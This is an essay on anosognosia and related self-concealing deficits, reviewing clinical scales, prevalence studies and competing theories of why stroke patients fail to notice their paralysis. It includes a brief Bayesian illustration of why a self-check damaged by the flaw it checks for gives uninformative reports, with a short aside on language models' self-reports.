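# Anosognosia, confabulation and the Dunning–Kruger effect as models of flaws that hide themselves

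## What does it mean for a flaw to hide itself?

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own neurological deficit, caused by brain damage or disease. The most studied form is anosognosia for hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body. A stroke in one half of the brain can paralyse the arm and leg on the opposite side, and some patients sincerely maintain that both still work. This is the clearest human case of a flaw that damages its bearer's ability to notice it.

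A short bedside examination can reveal anosognosia. The examiner asks a man with a paralysed left side why he is in hospital, and then whether he can move his left arm. He says he can. The examiner holds out a hand and says, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" The arm has not moved. Some patients admit that they did not reach the hand but still deny that anything is wrong with the arm. Others say they touched it. The questions come from a diagnostic interview that *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* used to sort sixteen patients into eight who were unaware of their paralysis and eight who knew of it.

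Older descriptions are similar. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) quotes the neurologist Gerstmann, who wrote in 1942 of patients who lift the healthy arm when asked to lift both, then insist that both went up. Arguing with patients seldom helps, and their belief can persist even after a demonstration that it is wrong. Some say they are too tired to move the arm, or not interested, as Azouvi and Peskine report in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*.

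The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia", from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", at a meeting in Paris on 11 June 1914. His paper, *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914), described two patients who were paralysed on the left side. One of them never mentioned the paralysis. When he asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else". A patient of his, when asked what was wrong with her, named a backache and phlebitis (an inflamed vein) and denied the paralysis. Babinski wrote cautiously that the patients "ignorent ou paraissent ignorer" (do not know of, or seem not to know of) their paralysis, in the French text that Viader reprints in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*.

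Babinski left out patients with dementia or marked mental decline, and *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) treats this exclusion as important to the definition. Unawareness of a paralysed arm is puzzling when the patient is otherwise lucid, since general confusion could explain it. In 1924 the physician Joltrain described a woman who had been under medical observation for diabetes and high blood pressure before her stroke. He found no change in her mind afterwards except the unawareness. She remembered falling and being unable to get up, and said, "It is curious, it is as if I had been paralysed." She remained unaware until her death twenty days later. A patient can also be unaware of only one of several deficits. Von Hagen and Ives reported in 1937 on a woman of 76 who knew that her memory was failing and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that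 her left leg was paralysed.

Blind patients can be unaware in the same way. In the late nineteenth century, von Monakow and then Gabriel Anton reported patients who had been blinded by brain damage and did not know it, a condition now called Anton's syndrome. Langer and Bogousslavsky trace a much older case to a letter by Seneca about a woman who lost her sight. She noticed that something was wrong but thought the house was dark, and she kept begging her keeper to take her out.

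The word is now used for other deficits too. Some patients with amnesia claim that their memory is perfectly normal, McGlynn and Schacter write, and patients with aphasia, a disorder of language after brain damage, often do not know that their speech makes no sense. Hulbig's *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) reports unawareness in 20 to 30% of people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. It is unknown whether one mechanism produces all of these, and Azouvi and Peskine leave the question open. Across these deficits, someone who believes that nothing is wrong has little reason to take part in treatment, and may insist on going back to work.

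### How clinicians measure unawareness

The standard scale is that of Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues, from 1986, which builds on an earlier interview by Cutting. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, set out its four scores:

- **0:** the patient reports the paralysis in reply to a general question about complaints.
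- **1:** the patient reports it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs.
- **2:** the patient acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it with the routine techniques of a neurological examination.
- **3:** the examiner can obtain no acknowledgement at all.

Each step gives the patient more evidence, and the score records how much they needed to acknowledge the deficit. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, for example, counted scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia and took its comparison patients only from those who scored 0.

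*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* includes a table of scores for eight patients with damage to the right half of the brain and spatial neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space. Six had a completely paralysed left arm, but their awareness of the paralysis differed. Three were fully aware of it, scoring 0, and the other three had little or no awareness, with one scoring 2 and two scoring 3.

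The interview is an imperfect measure of awareness. A patient in severe pain may know about the paralysis but still score 1, because the pain matters more and they don't mention the arm. Another may blame the weakness on arthrosis or an old operation, and some clinicians give such answers an intermediate score of 1.5. Patients who go through the interview several times can learn the expected replies. Awareness also comes and goes within a conversation, and some people admit that the left hand is hard to move and then claim to manage daily life without difficulty.

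A later test, the VATA-M (Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment), relies less on talk. The patient looks at drawings of everyday actions, eight that need both hands and four that need both legs, and rates how well he or she can do each one now. A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions, and the difference between the two totals measures unawareness. *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage* describes the version for the arms, in which each rating runs from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem). The largest possible difference is 24, when the patient rates all eight actions 0 and the caregiver rates them all 3. A difference above 16 counts as severe unawareness, 8 to 16 as moderate, and smaller differences as mild, down to a cut-off of 3.3 or 3.8, depending on the publication. The test also includes actions that need only one hand and actions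 that nobody can do, to detect patients who answer at random.

The VATA-M uses the caregiver's judgement as its standard, and caregivers can be wrong too. But the test needs some outside standard, because the patient's rating alone could not distinguish a healthy arm from a paralysed one.

Beccherle and colleagues put the frequency of anosognosia for hemiplegia after right-hemisphere damage between 15% and 54.1%, depending on the method. Some studies fall outside that range. Azouvi and Peskine list one that found it in 7% of 56 patients and another that found it in 58% of the right-hemisphere patients in a sample of 70. Much of the variation comes from when patients were examined, since unawareness is common in the first days and often fades within weeks. In one group of 58 patients, the rate fell from 32% at three days to 5% at six months. The Copenhagen Stroke Study, which enrolled patients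 with acute stroke, found anosognosia in 36% of those with right-hemisphere damage. A French study that used the same questionnaire at a later stage, in rehabilitation units, found a rate of 17%.

The measured rate of anosognosia also depends on which question patients are asked. Marcel and colleagues examined 42 right-hemisphere patients in 2004 and found 29% unaware of weakness in the arm, but 52% unaware that they depended on others in daily life. The rate depends on the threshold too, because counting a score of 1 as anosognosia gives a rate at least as high as starting at 2 in the same patients.

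In one Swedish survey of acute stroke, 21% of the patients could not complete the questionnaire. Damage to the left half of the brain often impairs language, so interviews miss some unaware patients with this damage. When researchers gave 33 such patients the VATA-M, 40% showed signs of unawareness according to Beccherle and colleagues, though Azouvi and Peskine's table has 29% for the same sample. Both figures are well above the 5 to 9% that large interview studies of acute stroke had found after left-sided damage. Unawareness still appears more common when the right half of the brain is affected. Doctors can put one half of the brain to sleep for a few minutes by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. In one such study, 30 of 31 people denied that their left side had been weak after an injection on the right, while 15 of 31 denied weakness on the right after an injection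 on the left.

Each of these figures is the share of a particular group of patients who failed a particular question at a particular time after the stroke, so there is no single true prevalence behind them.

### What makes a flaw self-concealing

A self-concealing flaw is an impairment that makes the person who has it less likely to notice it than if their ability to notice it were intact. Flaws can conceal themselves to different degrees. A patient with anosognosia who acknowledges their paralysis after a demonstration has a milder case than one who never does. The definition concerns only the person with the flaw, so a flaw can be self-concealing even if it is obvious to others, as when a visitor sees that the patient's arm does not move.

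Paralysis alone does not hide itself, since the three patients with complete paralysis were fully aware of it. The stroke must have damaged something else that accounts for the unawareness, and neurologists still dispute what. The flaw that hides itself is therefore the stroke damage as a whole, rather than the paralysis. Amnesia comes closer to hiding itself by its nature, because people learn that their memory is failing largely by remembering the times it failed, and a person whose memory is bad enough forgets those too.

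A flaw that hides itself is easily confused with one that nobody has looked for. A person with high blood pressure may feel well for years, but a cuff will detect the condition on the first attempt, and the condition does not distort the reading. The Bisiach scale separates these cases fairly well. A score of 1 may mean only that nobody had asked about the paralysis, but a patient who scores 2 or 3 has been asked directly and still has not reported it.

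Someone who lies about a flaw knows about it, unlike someone whose flaw hides itself. Babinski considered whether his patients were pretending, and Langer and Bogousslavsky report that he concluded they were not. In a simple test described by Beccherle and colleagues, the clinician moves the paralysed hand over to the patient's good side and makes the patient attend to it. Patients with anosognosia still deny the paralysis and even try to perform movements that are impossible for them, which someone hiding a known paralysis would have good reason to avoid. But other patients deny any weakness and yet never try to leave the chair unaided, so they may still have some knowledge of it that they cannot report.

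Motivated denial is the hardest case to rule out. McGlynn and Schacter reserve the term for patients who are in some sense aware of the deficit but unwilling to confront it, and use "anosognosia" for those who cannot become aware of it. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that Babinski raised both possibilities. The families of Babinski's patients thought the unawareness was a mercy and asked him not to disturb it. From the 1950s, Weinstein and Kahn argued that patients deny illness because they cannot tolerate it, and that this reflects their personality before the stroke. Their view dominated for some thirty years. It has some support from outside neurology, because people with heart disease also deny that they are ill, which apparently helps them in the first phase of recovery.

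The main difficulty for a motivational theory is that clinicians see more denial after damage to the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. A paralysed right arm is at least as bad as a paralysed left one, and for most people worse, so a wish not to know should produce more denial after damage to the left half. Weinstein himself, writing later with Friedland, accepted that a purely motivational theory could not properly explain this. The objection is somewhat weaker now that non-verbal tests have found previously missed unawareness after left-sided brain damage, but the barbiturate results suggest that a real difference remains. Motives may still add to a patient's resistance, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause.

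Making a flaw easier to admit might lead a person in motivated denial to report it, because they have already detected it and are avoiding that knowledge. If the flaw hides itself, the person may not have detected it, and so may have nothing to admit.

Babinski also described patients who know they are paralysed but do not seem to mind. He called this anosodiaphoria, or indifference to illness. Stone and colleagues found it in 27% of patients two to three days after a right-hemisphere stroke, and in 2% after a left-hemisphere one. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a systematic review, places it at the mild end of a range that ends in unawareness, while McGlynn and Schacter hold that a flat emotional reaction does not imply ignorance and should not be equated with it. McGlynn and Schacter are right on the definition used here, because an indifferent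 patient gives the correct answer when the examiner asks about the arm. The patient has detected the paralysis but lacks the concern that would normally follow.

### What an all-clear is worth

An example with invented numbers can show how much to learn from a report that nothing is wrong. Suppose that 20% of systems of some kind have a certain flaw, and that each system checks itself for it. The check catches the flaw 80% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent.

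Among 1,000 such systems, 200 have the flaw, and the check catches 160 of them and passes 40. It also passes 720 of the 800 systems without the flaw. Of the 760 systems reported as "all fine", 40 are therefore flawed, or about 5%. An "all fine" report is useful because it lowers the probability of a flaw from 20% to about 5%.

If the flaw also damages the check, so that the check catches only 10% of flaws, then 180 of the 200 flawed systems pass, along with the same 720 sound ones. Of the 900 systems that pass, 20% are flawed, which is the same rate as before the check.

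| Out of 1,000 systems | Check catches 80% of flaws | Flaw cuts the catch rate to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, report "all fine" | 40 | 180 |
| Sound, report "all fine" | 720 | 720 |
| **Chance of a flaw after "all fine"** | **5.3%** | **20%** |
| Flawed, raise an alarm | 160 | 20 |
| Sound, raise an alarm | 80 | 80 |
| **Chance of a flaw after an alarm** | **67%** | **20%** |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write p for the prior probability of the flaw, c for the catch rate and a for the rate of false alarms. After an "all fine" report the probability of a flaw is

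p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The report is informative only to the extent that the catch rate c differs from the false-alarm rate a. In the second case they are equal, so alarms are uninformative too, because a flawed system is no more likely to raise one than a sound system is. If the flaw pushed the catch rate below the false-alarm rate, say to 5%, an "all fine" report would slightly raise the probability of a flaw, to about 21%.

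Repeating the damaged check does not help either. A second independent "all fine" from the working check lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 1%, but a hundred from the damaged check leave it at 20%.

Suppose someone believes the check catches 80% of flaws, but the flaw has cut that to 10%. They will put the risk at 5% when it is four times that, and they won't discover the mistake from the reports, because the reports in the two columns read exactly alike. Learning the catch rate requires cases where the answer is known by other means. At the bedside, the examiner's demonstration and the caregiver's rating provide those answers.

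### Metacognition, calibration and language models

Psychologists' general term for this kind of self-checking is metacognition, which means judging and regulating one's own perception, memory, knowledge or performance. Hulbig describes it as a second level of activity above the one that does a task, such as reading a page or adding up a bill. The upper level keeps track of how the task is going and changes course if necessary.

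A flaw hides itself when it impairs both an ability and the person's judgement of that ability. The two can also fail separately. When researchers disrupt the outer side of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, people perform as well as before but judge their performance less accurately. In early Alzheimer's disease, patients' judgements about their memory may stay fairly accurate even as the memory itself gets worse.

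Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Someone can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong. A student who gets 70% of the answers right and is 70% confident in each is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ones to check again. An average over many topics can also hide a large error in one, as it would have for the woman of 76 who judged her memory and her arm correctly but was wrong about her leg.

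A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generates reports about itself by the same process it uses for any other answer. It is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights until the network predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in an enormous body of text, and then tune them further so that the output suits users. To produce an answer, the network computes a probability for each possible next piece, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed once training ends. If a user asks whether the last answer was correct, the question joins the text and the same weights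 generate a reply. That reply may depend on activations that carry information about the error, or it may merely resemble what people in the training text tend to write when asked such a question. In either case, a fault in the weights can affect both the answer and the report on it.

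## Why does the damage stop patients from noticing their paralysis?

Perhaps the patients cannot feel the arm. A stroke that paralyses a limb often also destroys proprioception, the sense of where a limb is and how it is moving without looking at it. Someone who tries to raise an arm without proprioception cannot feel that it has not moved. Babinski suspected that this loss played a critical part, and in 1990 Levine built a "discovery theory" on the same idea. He argued that losing an ability does not itself cause a feeling of loss, so people have to discover the loss by observing what they can no longer do. For instance, everyone has a blind spot in each eye, but hardly anyone notices it until shown how to find it.

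Spatial neglect would make the paralysis harder to discover, because a patient with neglect seldom looks at the left arm, and then neither touch nor sight reveals the paralysis.

### What goes along with unawareness

If these explanations are right, unaware patients should have lost more sensation or neglect the left side more than patients who know about their paralysis. Vocat, Staub and colleagues tested this in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) by following patients over time. They screened 337 people with right-hemisphere damage who came to two Swiss hospitals over eighteen months, and kept the 58 who had a weak or paralysed left arm and were well enough to test. They examined 50 of them about three days after the stroke, 44 after about a week and 19 after six months or more.

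In this group, the rate of unawareness (Bisiach scores of 2 and 3) fell from 32% at three days to 18% at one week and 5%, or one patient, at six months. Only 14 people took part all three times, so the percentages show the general course of the condition better than individual recovery.

Unawareness may be even more common when the stroke begins. When the researchers asked patients to recall the start of their stroke, only 35% could describe it adequately, and 63% said they had not thought of a neurological cause. Some had felt calm and believed that everything was fine. Such memories are unreliable, but Vocat and colleagues suggest that unawareness might be the usual state just after severe brain damage. If so, part of the puzzle is why some patients stay unaware when most others find out.

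The table gives some of the correlations between the severity of unawareness and other problems. Zero means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Problem | At three days | At one week |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of proprioception | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Loss of touch | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Spatial neglect | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Disorientation in time and place | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Weakness of the arm | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Low mood, as rated by the patient | −0.04 | 0.08 |

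When the researchers put the main deficits into one regression, only loss of proprioception independently predicted unawareness at three days. At one week, neglect and disorientation were independent predictors, and loss of proprioception no longer was. The researchers computed dozens of correlations without correcting for their number, so the weaker ones deserve little trust, but those for sensation at three days and for neglect are too strong to be chance results of running so many tests.

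Lost sensation and neglect therefore matter, but neither is sufficient or necessary for unawareness. Eight patients with the worst possible score for proprioception knew that they were paralysed, and so did one with severe neglect. Conversely, one unaware patient could still feel most of the small movements when the examiner moved their joints, and another showed no neglect on any of four tests but claimed to move a severely paralysed arm normally.

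The two deficits together had a larger effect than either alone. At three days, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of proprioception were unaware to some degree, compared with 8 of the 16 with only one of these deficits and 2 of the 14 with neither. (These 24 unaware patients must include mild cases, because only 16 had scored 2 or 3.) Unawareness also correlated with the number of different deficits a patient had (0.64).

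A general loss of insight would be another simple explanation, but the Swiss data are evidence against it. The researchers asked patients to estimate how many animals, or words beginning with M, they could name in a minute. The estimates were fairly normal and unrelated to unawareness of the paralysis. Patients also rated how well they could do everyday tasks such as combing their hair. Nobody overrated their right hand, but before trying, 69% overrated themselves on tasks that needed the left hand, and 54% still did so just after failing.

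Vocat and colleagues also compared unawareness of paralysis with unawareness of neglect, which they measured by comparing patients' ratings of their own neglect in daily life with nurses' ratings. The two were not significantly correlated, and they conclude that the brain monitors the two functions separately. But the correlations were 0.34 at one week and 0.57 at six months, and the second would be substantial in a larger group. With so few patients, a real connection could easily fail to reach significance. The word-naming result is better support for separate monitoring, because those correlations were close to zero.

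### Failing to notice that nothing moved

Another group of theories starts from how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to a process that predicts what the movement will feel like. A comparator then checks this prediction against the actual sensation. If the two match, the person simply experiences having moved. A large enough mismatch produces an error signal, as when someone lifts an empty suitcase they thought was full.

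Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review the experiments on this model in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Under the model, the feeling of having moved comes mainly from the prediction, and sensation corrects it only when something goes clearly wrong. Healthy people constantly adjust their movements without noticing. Some unawareness of one's own motor errors is therefore normal, and anosognosia may be an extreme form of it.

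Three groups of researchers have used the model to explain anosognosia, and they put the fault in different places.

| Account | Intention to move | Where the fault lies | What an attempt should feel like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | The comparator works but has no prediction to check | Nothing happened, and nothing is wrong |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Intact | Too little sensation returns from the arm | The arm moved |
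| Berti and colleagues | Intact | The comparator itself | The arm moved |

According to Heilman's feedforward theory, if a patient never forms an intention to move the left arm, the brain predicts no movement, so the arm's stillness matches the prediction. In 1994 his group tested this on a patient who was unaware of his weakness by recording the large chest muscles, which normally contract on both sides when a person uses either hand. Both muscles contracted when he squeezed a grip meter with his good hand, but neither did when he tried with the weak one. In the comparison patients, who knew about their weakness, both muscles contracted whichever hand they tried to use.

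Berti's group objected that the diagnosis was doubtful because this man could apparently still squeeze a little with the weak hand. Other recordings had the opposite result. In 1995, Hildebrandt and Zieger found muscle activity in the paralysed arm of a 59-year-old woman who denied her paralysis, both when she imagined movements and when she attempted tasks with that hand. In 2007, Berti's group found that a muscle at the back of an unaware patient's neck became active on the left side when they asked the patient to reach with the left arm. The evidence on each side comes from single cases, but it shows that patients can have anosognosia without lacking the intention to move, though a lack of intention may still be the cause in a few patients.

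The barbiturate test that puts half the brain to sleep gave mixed evidence. In 1997 Adair and colleagues asked four people who had become unaware of their weakness under the drug to try to move the paralysed arm. Three became more aware of the weakness after trying, which fits Heilman's theory because the attempt supplies the intention that the comparator lacked. The fourth became aware only after both trying and seeing the result, which suggests a failure to register the mismatch.

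In the most direct experiment on this question, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) gave a realistic rubber hand to four patients who were unaware of their left-side paralysis and four who were aware of theirs. The patients took the hand for their own. The experimenters either asked the patient to move the left hand, said that someone else would move it, or said that nobody would. They then asked, "Did your left hand move?" On the most important trials, the rubber hand stayed still.

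Unaware patients tended to say that the still hand had moved when they had meant to move it, but correctly said that it had not moved when they expected the experimenter to move it. The aware patients did not claim movement in either condition. Neglect cannot explain the difference, because the still hand lay in the same place each time and the patients could evidently see it well enough to report on it. Their own intention to move the hand misled them, which favours Berti's account over Heilman's and shows that a lack of sensation was not these patients' only problem. But the experiment included only four people with anosognosia.

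Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis found in 2009 that patients with anosognosia can still plan movements in their heads. They showed people a handle that was half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half the thumb would touch if they grasped it. They checked the answers for the paralysed left hand against how the right hand actually grasped the same handle, since the two hands mirror each other. Eight patients with anosognosia were right about 80% of the time, as were ten paralysed patients without it.

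In 2005, Berti's group reported that patients unaware of their paralysis had damage in premotor areas of the brain, which help to plan movements and probably to check them. If the same tissue does both jobs, one lesion can impair movement and stop the patient from noticing the impairment.

A broken comparator cannot be the whole explanation. Some patients deny that their arm is paralysed but admit that their leg is, so the brain would need several comparators that can fail separately, which Jenkinson and Fotopoulou think is possible. A harder problem is that a comparator checks movements while they are happening. That could explain why a patient believes in the moment that the arm went up, but not why the same patient still believes the arm works a week later, after falls, failed attempts to dress and many conversations with doctors.

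### Motivated denial and the anomaly detector

Weinstein and Kahn's theory of motivated denial has other problems besides the greater frequency of denial after right-sided damage. Damage to the nerves outside the brain can paralyse an arm just as completely, but patients with such damage almost never deny the paralysis. If patients denied paralysis because they could not bear it, they should also find a paralysed leg about as hard to accept as a paralysed arm, and pouring cold water into one ear should not restore their insight for a few minutes. Neither is true.

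Vocat's group looked for the personality that the theory predicts and did not find it. Patients rated themselves on eighteen scales, from worry to hostility, and completed a questionnaire on optimism, but none of the results was significantly related to unawareness. Nurses rated the unaware patients at three days as more passive, less worried and less interested in their care, but this may be an effect of the unawareness, since people who believe that their arm works have less to worry about. These tests rule out the idea that anosognosia is general cheerfulness. They would not detect a defence aimed only at the paralysis, and a motive may still help to sustain the belief once something else has started it.

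The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran proposed in the 1990s that these patients have lost a general detector of anomalies. On his account, the left half of the brain keeps up a consistent story about the world by explaining away small anomalies, while the right half tracks them and forces a new story when there are too many. After a stroke in the right half, the left half keeps explaining away anomalies, including the paralysis, with nothing to check it. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the theory in 2009.

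The loss of a general anomaly detector would explain both the resistance to argument and the link with the right hemisphere, but it should also make patients miss anomalies of every kind, and they do not. The four patients in the rubber-hand experiment noticed that a hand they expected someone else to move had stayed still. The loss of a general detector also does not easily explain why many patients deny one deficit and complain about another, like the woman of 76 who denied only the paralysis of her leg. If anomaly detection is faulty, something else must determine which anomalies the patient misses.

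### Two faults at once

Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart took this approach in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (2005). The two-factor theory came from work on delusions with a single theme, such as the Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. According to the theory, one fault gives the person abnormal or missing evidence. In Capgras delusion, this may be the loss of the warm response that a familiar face normally brings. But an odd experience is not enough to make someone believe in impostors, so a second fault, in how the person evaluates beliefs, must stop them from rejecting the idea.

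In paralysis, the first fault may be lost sensation, neglect or a damaged comparator, any of which can leave a patient without direct evidence that the arm isn't moving. Most people would soon work out the truth from what they see and what others tell them, as Vocat's eight patients without proprioception must have done. A patient whose ability to evaluate beliefs is also impaired does not, and keeps believing that the arm can move as it did before the stroke.

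The weak point of the two-factor theory is that its second factor had not been clearly defined. Coltheart and Davies, in *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*, admit that earlier accounts described it only in the most general terms, and they try to specify it. If it is defined as "whatever stops people from rejecting a false belief", every deluded patient has it by definition. For the claim to mean anything, the factor has to show up in some other task. Corlett has also challenged the evidence from Capgras patients on which the theory partly rests, and *Measles, magic and misidentifications* defends the theory against his criticism.

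Patrik Vuilleumier, one of the researchers in the Swiss study, has proposed a similar scheme that he calls the ABC model, for appreciation, belief and check. Appreciation is the patient's direct experience of how the limb is working, belief is what the patient assumes from past experience, and check is the effort to verify a doubtful assumption. If appreciation fails, belief fills the gap, and since the arm has always worked, the patient assumes that it works now. In a healthy person, doubt would then lead to a check, but the anosognosic patient doesn't check. Vuilleumier compares this failure with the opposite problem in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where people repeatedly check a door they have already locked.

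The ABC model allows for different mixtures of faults. A patient with good sensation might still be unaware if checking had failed badly enough, which would account for the few who were unaware despite feeling their joints move. Vocat and colleagues regard their results as broadly consistent with both theories, and they point out that the effects of neglect and loss of proprioception added up. But the ABC model places both deficits under appreciation. The counts show that more faults make unawareness more likely, but not that one of them has to be a fault of checking. Disorientation, which predicted unawareness at one week, comes closer to a problem with checking, as do memory difficulties, since patients may forget the result of a check.

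### Beliefs that do not move

The best evidence for a fault in revising beliefs comes from a word-guessing task unrelated to paralysis. In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) compared anosognosic patients with brain-damaged patients who were aware of their deficits and with healthy people. Participants received a series of clues to a word, each more informative than the last. After every clue, they guessed the word and said how confident they were.

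The anosognosic patients were overconfident from the early clues on, before they had enough information to determine the word. They often kept their guess even when a new clue contradicted it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not account for this, and everyone found the right word after the last clue, which made it obvious.

So these patients hold rigidly to beliefs about more than their paralysis, as the two-factor theory requires. But this rigidity cannot fully explain why they don't notice the paralysis. In the riddles, a decisive clue changed every patient's mind. At the bedside, patients who score 3 on the Bisiach scale get an equally decisive clue when they try to move their arm and it does not move, yet they still believe it is not paralysed.

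A piece of arithmetic makes it easier to see how a belief can survive such a clue. Suppose that a person rates an ability at b on a scale from 0 to 10, then tries to use it and observes a result r. The standard rule for combining the two is a precision-weighted average. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when uncertainty is small. Write P for the precision of the old belief and Q for the precision of the observation. The new belief is

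b + [Q / (P + Q)] × (r − b).

Suppose a patient rates their ability to put on a pair of gloves at 9, then tries and fails completely, scoring 0. If the belief and the observation have equal precision, the new belief is 9 + ½ × (0 − 9) = 4.5. If the belief is nine times as precise as the observation, the new belief is 9 + 1/10 × (0 − 9) = 8.1, so the patient still expects to do the task rather well just after failing it.

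In the second case, the rule gives the correct answer for those weights, 8.1. The weights are wrong, but the patient has no reason to suspect them, because a precise observation and a vague one that the brain wrongly treats as unimportant both lead to a smooth and sensible revision.

However, giving the evidence little weight can only delay the patient in noticing the paralysis. If the old belief counts as nine observations and each failure counts as one more, the estimate falls to 4.5 after nine failures and to 0.9 after eighty-one. A person with one working arm probably fails that often within days. For the belief to last for months, each failure would have to count for almost nothing, or the patient would have to lose what they learned from it before the next one.

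In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) looked for such failures of revision in 11 patients with anosognosia and 15 who knew they were paralysed. Each patient sat in front of a pair of gloves, a shirt or a knife and fork, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they could use both hands to put the gloves on, button the shirt or cut a steak. They then tried the task for up to a minute, rated the attempt, and rated again how well they would be able to do it. Patients did this once with the object 30 centimetres to the left of the body's midline and once with it 30 centimetres to the right, at least twenty minutes apart.

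Before trying, the anosognosic patients rated themselves much higher than the others did. After the attempt, most of them admitted that it had gone badly, whichever side the object was on. The side did matter when they were then asked to predict again. With the object on the right, their predictions mostly stayed close to the failure they had just reported. With it on the left, only three of the eleven kept to what they had just observed, and most raised their ratings again, so that they could report failing to put on the gloves and moments later expect to manage it.

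In the rubber-hand experiment, patients did not register that the hand was still. Here they mostly did, but the observation did not carry over to their general view of what they could do. The arithmetic also requires this gap between observation and general belief if the belief is to outlast any number of failures.

Kirsch and colleagues then used the formula to predict each patient's last rating. In one version, the precisions came from the patient's own confidence ratings. In the other, the weight of the new result was 1/(1 + n), where n was a score for spatial neglect, so a patient with a neglect score of 9 would lower their rating from 9 to 8.1 in the example above. On the right, neither version's predictions differed reliably from the actual ratings. On the left, the predictions based on confidence did differ reliably, and those based on neglect were closer to the actual ratings. The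 researchers conclude that neglect does not affect patients' ability to notice an error but lowers the weight they give it when they revise their beliefs.

I would not rely heavily on the model. The study had eleven unaware patients with one trial on each side, and data from so small a group may fail to rule out a wrong model. Each patient also has a single neglect score, which gives the same weight whichever side the object is on, so the formula cannot by itself produce the difference between left and right that was the main finding. That finding is better supported than the model, though it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04).

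### Where the damage lies

Theories that explain unawareness by a single process suggest that one brain area is crucial, but lesion studies have found different ones. In 2005, Berti's group linked unawareness to damage in the premotor cortex, and Karnath's group linked it to damage in the insula, a fold of cortex that helps people sense the state of their own bodies. Vocat and colleagues found that severe unawareness at three days was associated with damage to the front of the insula and the tissue beneath it. At one week it was also associated with damage to the premotor cortex and several other areas, including the hippocampus and amygdala, which serve memory and emotion. No region was damaged in every unaware patient.

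*Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* may explain the disagreement. The researchers compared 95 unaware patients with 79 aware ones, all with severe paralysis of the left arm. They laid a drawing of each lesion over maps of healthy people's nerve fibres to estimate which long connections the stroke had cut. Then they tested how much adding each kind of damage improved a statistical model that already included age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, weakness, neglect and memory.

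The researchers measured the improvement with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable under one model as under another. Damage to the insula alone gave a factor of 1.2, which is very little, and damage to the striatum, deep in the brain, gave 3.2. Each of four severed connections gave a factor between 180 and 571. The best model combined the connections with the damaged regions.

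The four connections belong to three networks. A premotor loop helps to plan and monitor movement, the limbic system deals with emotion and memory, and the ventral attention network draws attention to things that matter. The researchers infer that unawareness requires a failure to monitor movement together with trouble noticing what is important and revising beliefs about oneself. But they relied on other research for what the networks do, and did not test these functions in their patients.

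Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, reached a similar result with much poorer data. They traced the lesions in 28 published cases of anosognosia by hand from the printed pictures and compared them with the lesions of 35 other stroke patients with motor deficits. No region was damaged more often in the unaware patients, but their strokes had cut more of the connections between distant parts of the right hemisphere. Two of these connections are also among the four in the larger study.

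The comparison has serious limits, most of which the researchers list themselves, so the larger study is the better guide. Printed pictures show only a few slices of a brain, so the traced lesions were too small. Sixteen of the 35 comparison patients had left-sided strokes, which the researchers flipped to the right, although the result was similar without them. Neglect affected 22 of the 28 unaware patients and 12 of the others, and the analysis could not separate its effects from those of anosognosia. Both studies also used the same software to estimate the severed connections, so their agreement is not fully independent.

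### One mechanism or several?

Berti's group holds that anosognosia for hemiplegia has one cause, a damaged comparator, and that neglect does not contribute to it. Vocat and colleagues think that different combinations of deficits produce the same unawareness in different patients. Kirsch and colleagues also reject a single cause, but they don't think the deficits simply add up. In their view, the brain normally combines what it senses, what it attends to and what it believes about itself, and the stroke cuts the links between these functions.

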